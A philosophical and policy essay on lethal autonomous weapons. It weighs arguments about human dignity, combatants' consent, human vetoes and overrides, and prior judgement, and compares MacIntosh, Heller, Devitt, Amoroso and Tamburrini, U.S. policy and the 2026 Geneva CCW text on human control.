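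In a later paper, which Renic and Schwarz quote, Heyns adds that the target of an autonomous weapon has no way, "futile or not", of appealing to the humanity of the enemy. Critics will point out that a pilot cannot appeal to a human who fires a missile at him from fifty kilometres away. It also seems strange to say that a futile appeal protects anyone's dignity. Heyns may mean that a human who kills could have been moved by the victim's humanity, even if that was very unlikely. Renic and Schwarz similarly argue that it is wrong to subject people to systems that cannot properly weigh their moral worth, though they admit that two weapons with the same warhead do the same damage to a body.

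Defense One (2015), an American defence news site, published a reply to this argument. The article argues that it is a category mistake to demand moral respect from something incapable of it, and that nobody expects such respect from a bullet or a military dog. If killing requires moral reflection, the people who design and deploy the weapon can do it. A defender of dignity can agree that the weapon owes the pilot nothing but still say that the officers owe him a moment's thought before they kill him. The dispute is then about whether thinking about his squadron as a whole is enough.

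The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in "Robots and Respect" (2016) that letting a robot pick the target is profoundly disrespectful, because in a fundamental sense no one then decides whether the person targeted should live or die. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that fighting justly involves a relationship between persons, in which the attacker must acknowledge the features of the enemy that make it acceptable to attack him. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins set out and criticise Sparrow's argument in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*.

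Sparrow acknowledges a difficulty with this argument. It is not obvious how a machine could come between the commander and the target unless it were a moral agent, as another soldier would be. But if it were one, it could acknowledge the enemy's humanity itself, and nothing would be missing. Jenkins and Purves argue that a weapon that never hit civilians or surrendering soldiers would show more respect for people than ordinary warfare does. Sparrow answers that some weapons are evil in themselves, whatever their results. Jenkins and Purves, writing with Skerker, reply that the usual examples, such as poison gas and napalm, are evil because they cause gratuitous suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do.

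It is hard to say whether an override meets these concerns. Heyns (2017) argues about weapons that humans do not control, directly or remotely, after activating them. An officer who can stop the gun has some control over it but has not considered any particular pilot. With an override, the pilot who turns for home can at least hope that the officer will notice and stop the gun. That hope is probably not enough for Sparrow, because the override doesn't by itself lead anyone to consider the pilot before he dies.

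Dignity is irrelevant when the gun destroys an uncrewed drone and nobody is nearby. The ICRC says ethical concerns are most acute for weapons that target people directly, but notes that weapons aimed at objects can kill the people inside those objects. If dignity requires human consideration for a soldier on foot, it is hard to see why it should require less for a pilot.

### What combatants owe each other

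Skerker and colleagues think that Sparrow is right about the disrespect but has not found its source, which they look for in what soldiers on opposing sides have accepted from each other. On their account, a person who enlists gives up part of the right everyone ordinarily has not to be attacked. The soldier allows enemy combatants to attack him within the norms of war, and they allow the same in return, so neither wrongs the other by fighting. The soldiers never signed such an agreement, but Skerker and colleagues think we can model their relationship this way because both sides have a duty to support institutions that protect people's rights. They take part of this idea from Miller's earlier work on institutions, though they use it to reach a conclusion he would dislike.

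On this view, a person can give up a right only to someone able to bear duties, which involves understanding moral reasons and the value of human life. Skerker and colleagues argue that we come to understand this value by caring about our own projects and knowing that we will die. A machine that felt nothing could obey every rule about killing without understanding why the rules mattered. Soldiers therefore cannot have given machines permission to attack them.

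An officer who has permission to attack you also cannot pass that permission to a robot. If you let an accountant see your financial records, he may not send them to another firm for a second opinion, and an executive with authority to negotiate a contract may not hand the negotiations to his seven-year-old daughter. Likewise, an officer who has a robot attack you breaks the terms on which you both agreed to fight, and you can reasonably resent him for it even if the robot kills you cleanly.

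A critic can respond that the officer does nothing wrong by using the weapon, whether it is simple or sophisticated. If it is simple, it is a tool, and the officer who uses it is the one who kills. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers can give it permission after all.

The paper accepts what the critic says about simple weapons and rejects the rest. It explains that soldiers break the rules of war through three kinds of mistake. They may get the facts wrong, as when they take a camera for a gun, judge the facts correctly but react too slowly or miss, or know all the facts and weigh them badly. A machine could outperform people by making far fewer mistakes of the first two kinds, without any of the understanding that makes someone a moral agent. So a weapon might follow the rules well enough to count as selecting the target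 and still be unable to receive anyone's permission.

This reply is plausible, but accepting the point about simple weapons limits the argument. The ship's gun is fairly simple, so it could count as a tool, and the argument would then give no reason to object to its use. The argument applies more strongly to the use of a drone that searches a battlefield for people and identifies which are combatants.

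An override would not by itself remove the objection to a sophisticated weapon. The enemy has given people permission to attack him, but a supervisor who merely could have stopped the drone has not selected him as a target. If the supervisor examined the target and chose to let the attack proceed, it would be more natural to say that a human attacked him. An uncrewed target has no rights to give up, so destroying it breaks no agreement, although the account also covers civilians whom a strike might kill as a side effect.

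The argument also depends on the disputed assumption that soldiers on both sides have equal permission to fight, whatever the justice of their cause. Critics often think that a soldier who fights for an unjust cause loses his protection from attack because of the wrong he is doing. If so, he loses it without giving anyone permission to attack him, and it may not matter whether the attacker could receive such permission. Skerker and colleagues say they don't expect to persuade people who reject their assumption. They also take no position on whether the wrong they describe outweighs the good that such weapons might do, so someone who accepted their whole argument could still think it right to use a sophisticated autonomous weapon to save a ship.

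### Renic and Schwarz on killing by category

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz are more interested in what happens to armies that kill systematically than in any single strike. They worry about violence dominated by classification and calculation. An AI-enabled weapon has to identify its targets by comparing sensor data with patterns it has learned. Whether it attacks someone may then depend on how closely his data match the pattern, and have little to do with who he is or what he intends. Renic and Schwarz argue that this makes it easier to treat the targets as objects and weakens the moral restraint of the people who operate the system.

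For the second effect they draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in mass killing. Kelman identified three processes:

- Authorisation: a legitimate authority orders or tolerates the violence, so people stop asking whether it is right.
- Routinisation: the organisation splits the work into small technical tasks, so the question rarely comes up.
- Dehumanisation: people stop regarding the victims as human, and lose some of their own capacity to act as moral agents.

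Renic and Schwarz expect all three to occur with autonomous weapons. They think operators will defer to a computer that seems more rational than they are, and that nobody will feel responsible for a killing when designers, programmers and commanders each handle one part of it.

Renic and Schwarz's historical cases include the Vietnam War, in which American commanders measured success by counting enemy dead. This encouraged units to kill as many suspected enemies as they could, and soldiers came to see anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. A later case is the American drone campaign, which officials first justified as a way of killing confirmed, top-level terrorists. Standards fell as the strikes became routine. President Obama later said that the machinery had become too easy to use and that he had to remind those involved that it was not target practice. Renic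 and Schwarz stress that they do not consider autonomous weapons morally equivalent to the worst episodes they discuss, which include the Nazi camps.

One objection is that human passion has caused many atrocities, and machines feel no hatred. Renic and Schwarz accept this. They think autonomous weapons would reduce crimes of rage but increase those committed coldly, which may be worse. A more serious problem is that humans fired the weapons in all these cases, including American soldiers in Vietnam and drone crews. If human involvement in every strike did not stop restraint from eroding there, it is unclear how much the each-use requirement would do so elsewhere.

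Renic and Schwarz can answer that these people had largely stopped judging. The system had already defined who the enemy was, and they approved killings with little thought. A soldier in that position could still look at a farmer in black clothes and refuse to shoot, which a machine cannot do. This is a fair answer, but it means their argument supports only a demanding version of the requirement, in which people have the time and freedom to judge for themselves. Their argument supports other reforms at least as strongly, such as abolishing body counts and narrowing the categories of people soldiers may attack.

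They explicitly criticise on-the-loop weapons too. They argue that an operator who has seconds to respond becomes one more component of the system, with little or no ability to intervene. Their case is weakest for the ship, because the category "aircraft now attacking us", unlike "men in black clothes", is based on what people are doing. They themselves say that the problem is especially serious in counterterrorism and in cities, where a weapon would have to do much more than recognise uniformed enemies.

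Their argument is also about tendencies, so it cannot show that every use of such a weapon is wrong. A navy might use automatic mode once in ten years, after careful thought, without corrupting anybody, and that would be enough for Miller. But a government deciding whether to buy these weapons for its whole fleet has good reason to ask what years of routine use would do to the crews. Even strikes on uncrewed targets could matter. Shooting down a missile puts no person into a category, but a crew that leaves the gun in automatic mode against missiles every night may eventually leave it on when crewed aircraft approach, without anyone deciding to.

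## The view that a prior judgement is enough without an override

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post by the philosopher Erich Riesen on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches a limited area for enemy radars and attacks them. In at least one of its settings, nobody supervises it. Suppose a commander spends a day studying the area, satisfies herself that only the enemy operates radars there and that no civilians live near them, and launches the drone. Permissive authors think she may already have made every judgement that morality requires of her. In their view, being able to call the drone off might be useful, but it is optional and would sometimes do more harm than good. Riesen considers it an empirical question whether a weapon can reliably carry out "the moral judgments that humans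 have made ahead of time".

### MacIntosh's cases

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh defends this view at length in *Fire and Forget* (2021). He imagines a commander who is rational, has morally good aims and uses the best information she has when she decides whether to activate a weapon. She takes discrimination, necessity and proportionality into account, and chooses the action with the highest moral expected utility. She calculates an action's moral expected utility by multiplying the moral value of each possible outcome by how probable the action makes it, then adding up the results.

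MacIntosh lists thirteen kinds of case, many of them overlapping, in which such a commander could rightly let the weapon finish without a further human decision. His reasons are roughly these:

- The commander knows most when she activates the weapon. Later, the confusion of battle might mislead her, or horror might tempt her to abandon an attack that would save more lives in the long run.
- A threat will deter the enemy only if he believes that nobody will call off the attack.
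- Nobody can recall the weapon, as with a bullet, or the only way to recall it is by a radio link that the enemy might hack.
- A human would be slower or less precise than the weapon, so more of the wrong people would die.
- Killing would traumatise or coarsen the person who did it, or the members of a group would each recall their own drone to avoid being the one who killed.
- It would be worse to choose the victims one by one. MacIntosh thinks that throwing a grenade into a room is less bad than deciding which person in it gets which piece of shrapnel, even if the injuries are the same.
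- The weapon is learning to make better moral decisions, and engineers can copy what it learns into other weapons.
- There are too few soldiers to guard a place such as a remote power station.

The radio link could cause more deaths than it prevents, as some invented figures show. Suppose a commander is about to launch a drone at a missile launcher, and there is a 4% chance that something will change after launch so that the attack kills 50 civilians, an average of two deaths. With a radio link, an operator would notice the change in time to stop the attack in three cases out of four, which prevents 1.5 deaths on average. But if there is a 5% chance that the enemy will use the link to take over the drone and kill 100 people, the link adds five deaths on average, and the commander should do without it. She should keep it if the chance of a takeover is below 1.5%.

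Whether an override is harmful on a particular weapon depends on how well engineers can protect the override. For example, they might build a link that accepts only an order to stop, so that an enemy who hacked it could save himself but could not turn the weapon on anyone else. MacIntosh adds that if nobody can stop a weapon that will take a long time to arrive, a commander who discovers a mistake may have to warn the people it will hit.

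MacIntosh also describes a weapon that defends an aircraft carrier by shooting down whatever appears on its radar. It gives priority to things that are large, fast and very close, and that return no civilian transponder signal when queried. He says that nothing needs to be over an aircraft carrier, so anything there is an enemy. But the carrier's own aircraft are often there, and an airliner with a broken transponder might stray into the area. In a 2014 draft, *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, MacIntosh said that identifying things in one's surroundings is among the hardest skills to automate, and the carrier's defence depends on that skill.

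MacIntosh opposes putting a human on the loop in such cases because the weapon would have to slow down to give the operator time to decide. This is a good objection to the delay before each attack that Miller describes in his policy note, if the delay lets attackers through, but it doesn't apply to a switch like the one on Miller's ship, where the gun fires at full speed until someone stops it.

A veto can also burden the person who holds it. MacIntosh notes that some people in the loop follow such strict procedures that they decide almost nothing, yet still feel guilty about the deaths. Riesen thinks guilt does less harm when many people share it. He would rather have a panel of eleven than a single commander decide on a strike that would also kill three civilians, even if both were equally likely to be right. He compares this to pain, where it is better for 100 people to feel one unit than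 for one person to feel 100. Autonomous weapons, he says, would spread the guilt among designers, testers and regulators. But guilt also restrains people. Riesen replies that a machine won't behave any worse because humans share the blame. That is true, but sharing the blame might weaken the restraint of the officials who decide how often to use the machine.

### The last moment before the strike

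O'Connell wants a human to make the final decision to kill just before the strike. MacIntosh compares this to the last phone call to a governor who might stay an execution, and replies that we need some evidence that another look would help. We could always be mistaken, and if that were reason enough to reconsider, we would have to reconsider every decision as soon as we made it, and could never act.

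MacIntosh also thinks that only some reasons for calling off an attack are good ones. If a commander knew from the start that she would feel compassion for the victims, she has already taken this into account, so it is not a good reason to recall the weapon. If she learns that many more people will die than she expected, she should reconsider. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's work suggests a harder case, in which someone about to kill finds any death more horrible than she had thought, without learning anything new about the numbers. MacIntosh accepts that some attacks might teach a person this, and says that we should keep those weapons recallable or build weapons that can learn it themselves. In other cases, he thinks, the commander can learn afterwards by surveying the scene, watching film of it and talking to witnesses and relatives, though this may improve only her later decisions and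 comes too late for the people already killed.

These are good replies to a duty to reconsider, but an override doesn't impose one. Similarly, a receipt lets you return a purchase that turns out to be broken without obliging you to keep reconsidering it. By MacIntosh's own standard, a commander who can keep an override without any disadvantage should usually do so, because she might learn that the facts have changed. The exceptions are when she has reason to distrust her later self or needs the enemy to believe that she cannot back down.

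Even when someone should reconsider, MacIntosh does not think it has to be a human. He says we would choose a good robot that would kill only the right person over a bad human who would kill the wrong one. He thinks we should want "meaningful moral control", by which he means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about.

This view won't satisfy people who think we owe a human judgement to the person we kill. MacIntosh asks them to imagine that Islamic State is about to overrun their village and that an automatic sentry gun is the only defence. Surely, MacIntosh argues, they would switch it on, even if death by robot is undignified. They probably would, but this shows only that other considerations can outweigh the requirement for a human judgement, which stricter authors can accept.

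### Arrows, torpedoes and mines

Almost nobody believes that it is always wrong to use arrows, shells and bullets, even though nobody can call them back once they are fired. This suggests that a weapon can be acceptable even if nobody can reconsider at the moment of impact. It doesn't refute the each-use requirement, however, because an archer can look at her target and judge it before she shoots. Refuting that requirement would take examples of acceptable weapons whose users never judge the particular target.

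Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, offers several. He is answering the ICRC, which says that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target, place and moment, but only a kind of target, an area and a period. Heller replies that armed forces have fought like this for decades without significant ethical objection:

- The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range after a helicopter crew has detected something by sonar and fired it.
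- The CAPTOR mine, which the US used during the Cold War, lay in deep water and fired a torpedo at any submarine that sounded Soviet.
- In barrage fire, soldiers fill an area with fire instead of aiming at a given target.

If any of these can be permissible, a human does not have to judge every target. Anyone who still requires a human to judge each use must either say that these are always wrong or find a relevant difference between them and weapons that humans can override.

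The best reply is that, in the acceptable cases, a human has specified the target or the place so narrowly that little depends on the weapon's selection. The British Brimstone missile, another of Heller's examples, can find a tank by its radar signature. If a pilot sees five enemy tanks on an empty road and launches one missile, she doesn't know which tank it will hit. The reply still succeeds, because she has judged all five and there is nothing else nearby for it to hit. But if she launches the missile at a wood where someone reported tanks an hour ago, it might find a tank she has never considered, such as an abandoned one with children playing on it. The Mark 46 can raise the same problem, because the crew has evidence of one submarine and the torpedo may find another.

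The reply fails for the CAPTOR mine. When a crew lays it, there may be no submarine within a hundred miles. The crew has chosen the place and the kind of target, but nobody has judged the particular submarine that comes months later. The each-use requirement therefore rules out the mine, even in waters that only enemy submarines use. Some people will accept this result. O'Connell has suggested refitting intercontinental missiles so that someone could abort them, and many states have banned anti-personnel landmines.

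MacIntosh thinks landmines are objectionable because they stay dangerous after the war, when their use would foreseeably need reconsidering. He would accept mines that decay into something harmless, or that their owners can switch off and collect, especially where only the enemy could reach them. This is plausible, but it shows how much time matters. MacIntosh says the difference between a weapon that strikes seconds after the decision to use it and one that strikes years later is "merely one of degree". But differences of degree can matter, as they do between a driver who blinks and one who shuts his eyes for ten seconds. Someone who accepts such mines must give up the requirement that a human judge each use, but need not accept a drone that searches a town for a week.

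### Heller on human failings

People may accept all this and still want a human to decide at the last moment because they think humans judge better than machines. Heller has collected a great deal of psychological research against that assumption. In one study, anxious police officers shot surrendering suspects in almost one case in five. In another, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants.

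In the study closest to the case of the ship, trained naval officers at a simulated air-defence post judged how threatening each incoming aircraft was. They ignored how common each kind of aircraft was and how reliable their sources were, and they remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

In 1988, a similar mistake led the American warship USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Heller cites an analysis that attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The captain had provisionally judged that the aircraft was an attacker, and he kept to that judgement even though his crew said more than once that it might be civilian. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the operators ignored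 this.

Heller thinks people judge better in "the cooler moments before combat begins", when they are less tired, frightened and angry, and have time to compare options. He would therefore replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Before a mission, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure the weapon could attack it at least as well as soldiers could.

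Calm people make mistakes too. In 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Heller counts this as confirmation bias, because the operators ignored signs that they were watching civilians. But they ignored those signs because they expected a suicide attack from a car of that make and model in that place. A weapon programmed beforehand with the same description would probably have attacked the same car.

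Heller's evidence is also mostly about people who fire rather than people who hold a veto. The captain of the Vincennes mistakenly ordered a shot, which a supervisor with only a veto cannot do. Such a supervisor can wrongly stop the weapon and let an attacker through, or fail to stop it when she should. Heller thinks supervisors will often fail to stop it because they trust reliable machines too much. That would often make the veto useless, but not harmful. He also warns that people who distrust a machine may override it when it is right, but his examples are the Vincennes and a warship that collided with a tanker after its captain distrusted a new navigation system. To show that a veto on a weapon does more harm than good, he would need evidence that supervisors lose more by stopping good attacks than they gain by stopping bad ones.

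### Advance control directives

If people should judge the use of force before the battle, they need a way to do it thoroughly. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes a document for this purpose, called an advance control directive. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments, such as tube feeding, they would refuse if they became too ill to decide.

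An advance control directive would govern an autonomous system during a period when humans cannot intervene. It might act too fast for them, or do so little for so long that they stop paying attention. A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would test the system in simulations, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow what happened. The directive would contain:

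- a description of the system, including its range, sensors and weaknesses
- the terrain and weather in which it may operate
- the missions it may carry out and the limits on them
- the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for what, from the manufacturer to soldiers working beside the system
- safety procedures
- plans for retrieving damaged machines
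- the records it must keep for later review.

In one of Devitt's less controversial examples, a group of smart torpedoes is sent to disable a ship. Their commander might confine them to one stretch of water for six hours and list the types of vessel they must never attack. If they hit the wrong ship, investigators could see what she had authorised and what she had overlooked. Devitt argues only that a weapon should have a directive if using it is justified, and does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

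Devitt admits that the medical precedent isn't encouraging. Much evidence shows that care directives do not improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition can change rapidly near the end of life and nobody can discuss every possibility in advance. She replies that engineers can limit a machine to a small set of actions, and that it will not deviate from its instructions. This helps with torpedoes in open water, where little is likely to surprise the commander, but not much in a town, where a weapon could follow its instructions in a situation that nobody had imagined when writing them.

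In a hospital, a relative or doctor reads the patient's advance directive and works out what she would have wanted. Nobody can interpret a commander's directive in this way for a weapon that is out of contact. A patient's directive has authority because it concerns her own body, whereas a commander's concerns other people's lives. Even a directive that shows the commander thought carefully about killing them cannot make her decision right.

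### The disagreement with Miller

Miller also requires a prior judgement, so he could adopt Devitt's directives and add an override. Unlike the permissive authors, he wants to prohibit weapons that nobody can override. The two sides should nearly agree about the ship's gun, because an override switch has few drawbacks there and MacIntosh's commander would normally keep it. They disagree about drones designed to operate under radio jamming and about mines like CAPTOR.

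Miller has to explain why the lack of an override should rule out such a weapon even when the prior judgement is as good as the one he accepts for the ship. If his reason is that supervisors catch mistakes, the prohibition ought to depend on how many mistakes are likely, and a mine in waters that only enemy submarines use might make very few. He also has to say whether he would prohibit the Mark 46 torpedo, assuming nobody can stop it after launch. He could perhaps call the torpedo an in-the-loop weapon when a crew fires it at a submarine they have identified, but he cannot say that about the mine.

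Those who think a prior judgement is enough have to show that what the commander knew at launch will still be true when the weapon strikes, that the weapon will reliably recognise its targets, and that no feasible override would improve matters. MacIntosh can largely take this for granted in his examples, because his commander is rational, well-meaning and careful. She is about as idealised as the soldier Heller accuses his opponents of imagining. But a law has to govern commanders who are tired, ambitious or badly informed. Miller could therefore accept that a few attacks with out-of-the-loop weapons would be justified and still want to prohibit the weapons, because armies allowed to use them would do so far more often than they should.

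## The view that the requirement depends on weapon, target and place

A law written with tired, ambitious or badly informed commanders in mind can set different rules for different weapons. It could let a ship's gun fire at missiles while an officer stands ready to stop it, but require a person to choose each target for a drone over a town. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report by Amoroso and Tamburrini for ICRAC, proposes rules of this kind.

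People who hold this view think that most attempts to define meaningful human control fail because they apply one formula to every weapon. The Dutch government, for example, has held that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. That may be true when the target is a known bunker. But if a weapon looks for targets after launch, it could attack things that no planner knew about and still meet the Dutch formula. A formula strict enough to prevent this would restrict a system that shoots down incoming rockets as tightly as a weapon that hunts people among civilians.

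### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini use a scale that they adapt slightly from Noel Sharkey, whose conditions for control O'Connell endorses:

1. A human selects and engages the targets and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests several targets, and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the targets, and a human must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and engages the targets, while a human supervises and can override its choices or abort the attack.
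5. A program selects and attacks targets to meet goals that humans set when they planned the mission or activated the weapon, and no human is involved after that.

The first three levels describe human-in-the-loop weapons, and the fourth describes human-on-the-loop weapons. The fifth includes weapons that nobody can stop and, presumably, weapons that somebody could stop but nobody is watching.

The second and third levels are easy to confuse. At the second, an operator might see six vehicles on her screen and pick one. At the third, the computer has already picked one, and she approves or rejects it. She can approve it without thinking, whereas choosing among six at least makes her compare them. But the scale ranks weapons only by who decides, and an operator at any level can decide badly. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add requirements for training and design. Operators must learn where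 the weapon tends to fail, and the weapon must give them information they can understand and an explanation of why it proposes a target.

### The if-then rules

On this view, humans have three jobs in the use of a weapon. The first is to catch its mistakes before they kill civilians, because programs that learn from data can make bizarre errors that a person would notice at once. The second is to be accountable. If a weapon does something that would be a war crime had a soldier done it, the commander, the programmers and the manufacturer may each say they could not have foreseen it, and a court may find that none of them had the intent or knowledge needed for a conviction. The third is to make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, because respect for human dignity requires that a moral agent make them rather than a machine.

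How much control these jobs take depends on the situation, so each rule has an "if" part that describes the situation and a "then" part that sets the level. The "if" part covers:

- what the weapon is for, including whether it attacks or defends, whether humans knew about the target beforehand, and whether there are people in it
- where it will operate, including whether civilians or friendly forces are nearby and how quickly things change there
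- how it works, including whether it loiters, learns or coordinates with others in a swarm.

One such rule might require a human to supervise, and be able to override, any weapon that only defends against uncrewed objects and whose surroundings are predictable enough.

When no rule applies, humans must have control at level 1 or 2. States can relax this default only by agreeing internationally on a written exception, and no exception can allow level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that level 3 may be enough when planners have already chosen the target, or when a human confirms that there are no civilians in a predictable area. They suggest level 4 for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as the Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and MANTIS, a German system that protects bases. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm always counts in favour of more human control.

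They have since narrowed the cases in which a veto is enough to defences that strike only objects. If there are people in the target, somebody must approve the strike, even on the high seas or in a desert with no civilians. They reason that the person approving it can check whether anyone there is wounded, surrendering or otherwise out of the fight.

Ruling out level 5 does not rule out every missile that picks its own target. If a pilot orders the destruction of a particular line of enemy tanks and her missiles divide the tanks among themselves, she has still chosen the targets, so this counts as level 1. But ruling out level 5 would still exclude a Brimstone missile that searches an area for whatever tanks it can find. The Royal Air Force's rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow an early version that worked only in this way, and in 2007 the air force asked for a modification that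 let a human select the target by laser. That weakens Heller's claim that armed forces have used such weapons for decades without significant ethical objection, though an air force can have political as well as moral reasons for strict rules.

### Three cases

Suppose the gun on a warship detects a missile and fires at it while an officer watches. Level 4 is enough here. The gun is defending the ship, and there is little else nearby to hit. Nobody is inside the missile, so there is no decision about anyone's life to reserve for a human. The officer can stop the gun if it turns towards a friendly helicopter, and the captain who put it in automatic mode can be held responsible for doing so.

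If crewed aircraft attack instead, a veto is still enough under the ICRAC report's version of the exception, because the gun is defending an occupied vehicle. Under the narrower version, the officer has to approve each shot. She cannot do this when forty aircraft attack at once, and the ship may be lost.

A drone that circles near a town for hours looking for enemy vehicles falls under the strictest requirement in either version. It is attacking, it finds its targets during the mission, and a lorry that was on an empty road when the drone found it may be outside a school when the drone strikes. The drone may show its operator several vehicles, but she must choose which to attack. A veto would not be enough, however attentive she was. If the enemy jams the radio link, the drone must not fire, because attacking without her would be level 5. This could put an army at a serious disadvantage where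 jamming is common, but so could Miller's ban on out-of-the-loop weapons.

South Korea's Super aEgis II, a sentry gun for the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea, can reportedly operate without human approval. Someone crossing the zone may be an attacker or a defector with his hands up. The narrower rules require a human to approve each shot even if no civilians can get into the zone. The ICRAC report's wording is less clear. The exception for a veto would literally cover a gun that shot everyone who approached a barracks, because a barracks is an occupied site. Amoroso and Tamburrini surely didn't intend this, since their examples are all defences against missiles, rockets and the like. Limiting the exception to objects solves the problem, but it also excludes a gun that fires at crewed aircraft, which is the case Miller most wants to allow.

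### Different starting points

Miller would also accept a human veto as enough against the missile, and he would want a human to decide whether to strike the vehicles near the town and, in most circumstances, the person at the border. But he asks whether the circumstances demand a judgement on each strike and whether a human-in-the-loop weapon would work, while Amoroso and Tamburrini assume that a human must choose the targets and ask whether states have agreed on an exception.

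This matters most in situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose uncrewed boats attack a convoy in mid-ocean, and the only effective defence is a swarm of small drones that chases them down. If no civilians are near and an officer can recall the swarm, Miller could permit its use. Under the if-then rules, the convoy is not allowed to use the swarm until states agree on a rule for defensive swarms, which could take years.

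The two views are partly answers to different questions. Miller asks whether using a weapon in a particular engagement can be morally permissible, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini are drafting a law. Driving through a red light on an empty road may endanger nobody, but a law against it is still good, because drivers allowed to judge whether the road was empty would sometimes be wrong. Similarly, a strict default makes sense if commanders are bad at predicting what autonomous weapons will do on a crowded battlefield. But it also harms some people, such as a crew that drowns because no exception covers the weapon that could have saved them.

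For the same reason, an international agreement cannot make a veto morally sufficient. If a veto is enough for the ship's gun, it was enough before any treaty. The point of requiring agreement is to stop each government from writing exceptions for weapons it has just bought.

Their appeal to dignity raises a separate problem, because it concerns the morality of each decision and not just the best law. If dignity requires a human to make every decision that affects people's property, a computer must not decide even to intercept a missile, since the missile belongs to someone. They would do better to drop property from the principle. The principle would then support their narrower exception, because a pilot's life is at stake when the gun fires at his aircraft. But it would also make the exception harder to relax, since no amount of evidence that the gun was accurate would show that a human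 had made the decision.

### The American directive

American policy also sets different rules for different cases, but the government writes its own exceptions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't specify what level is appropriate for a given weapon.

The 2012 version resembled the if-then rules in some respects. It made an exception for supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms and bases, and it allowed unsupervised weapons to use only non-lethal means, such as electronic jamming, against equipment. But senior officials could approve weapons outside these categories, so a weapon that failed an American review one year could pass the next without any other state's agreement.

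The 2023 version of the directive keeps the phrase about human judgement, pending the review that the White House has ordered. The directive is a policy, so the executive can revise it, and Congress could also intervene. In June 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), that would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its introduction alone does not change the current rules.

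### The Geneva text of September 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful. A group of government experts spent three years there drafting elements of a possible international instrument. The group adopted its non-binding report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

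EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the report covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, without intervention by a human operating them. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that what matters is what a system can do. The ship's gun therefore seems to be covered when it can fire at crewed aircraft in automatic mode, even if an officer is standing at the switch. According to an automatically generated United Nations transcript, he also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified and a class of targets within which the system decides what to strike. Only the second clearly makes a weapon autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw a similar distinction between a line of tanks and an area to search.

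The lawyer Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! post, points out that a weapon may now be a network. One sensor finds a target, another part checks it and a third fires, and these roles may change during the battle. This complicates if-then rules, because people can't always know in advance which combination of parts the "if" has to describe.

The report is less definite about what it requires of humans. The following week, in den Bosch presented it at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law of armed conflict, along with measures for exercising them. Nothing he described amounts to a duty to judge each strike. Even a duty to judge each attack would not require a judgement on each strike, because in law one attack may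 contain many strikes.

The order of the words was contentious. For years, drafts had referred to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The campaign group Article 36, which did much to popularise the idea of meaningful human control, called such phrases an "overarching shorthand" that needed more specific rules, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March 2026 several states still wanted binding language built on the drafts' phrase. Under the ground rules in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did, so any phrase could still change at the last minute.

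This phrase became "control and human judgment". Read naturally, the old phrase requires human control, but technical controls, such as software that keeps a drone inside a set area, could partly satisfy the new one. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over the weapon. It said that humans might exercise judgment through design, operating limits, planning and activation. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only part of the controls needed to comply with the law. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to apply to both nouns.

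Other governments disagreed about when humans must be able to act. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on the drafts, records a proposal that humans should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation", which would have required something like an override. Singapore objected that a human was unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Canada said humans could take the necessary measures before or during an attack, depending on the context. But Bangladesh wanted judgement to remain meaningful in relation to the circumstances in which force is applied, and warned against making human involvement merely remote or procedural.

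Shortly before the group adopted the text, Türkiye's delegate said that the text's references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. She also said that the text allowed for autonomous functions within limits that a human had already authorised. That is close to the view that a prior judgement is enough. Russia agrees that human control matters but wants each state to choose its form. Austria, which says humans must always remain in control, told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations.

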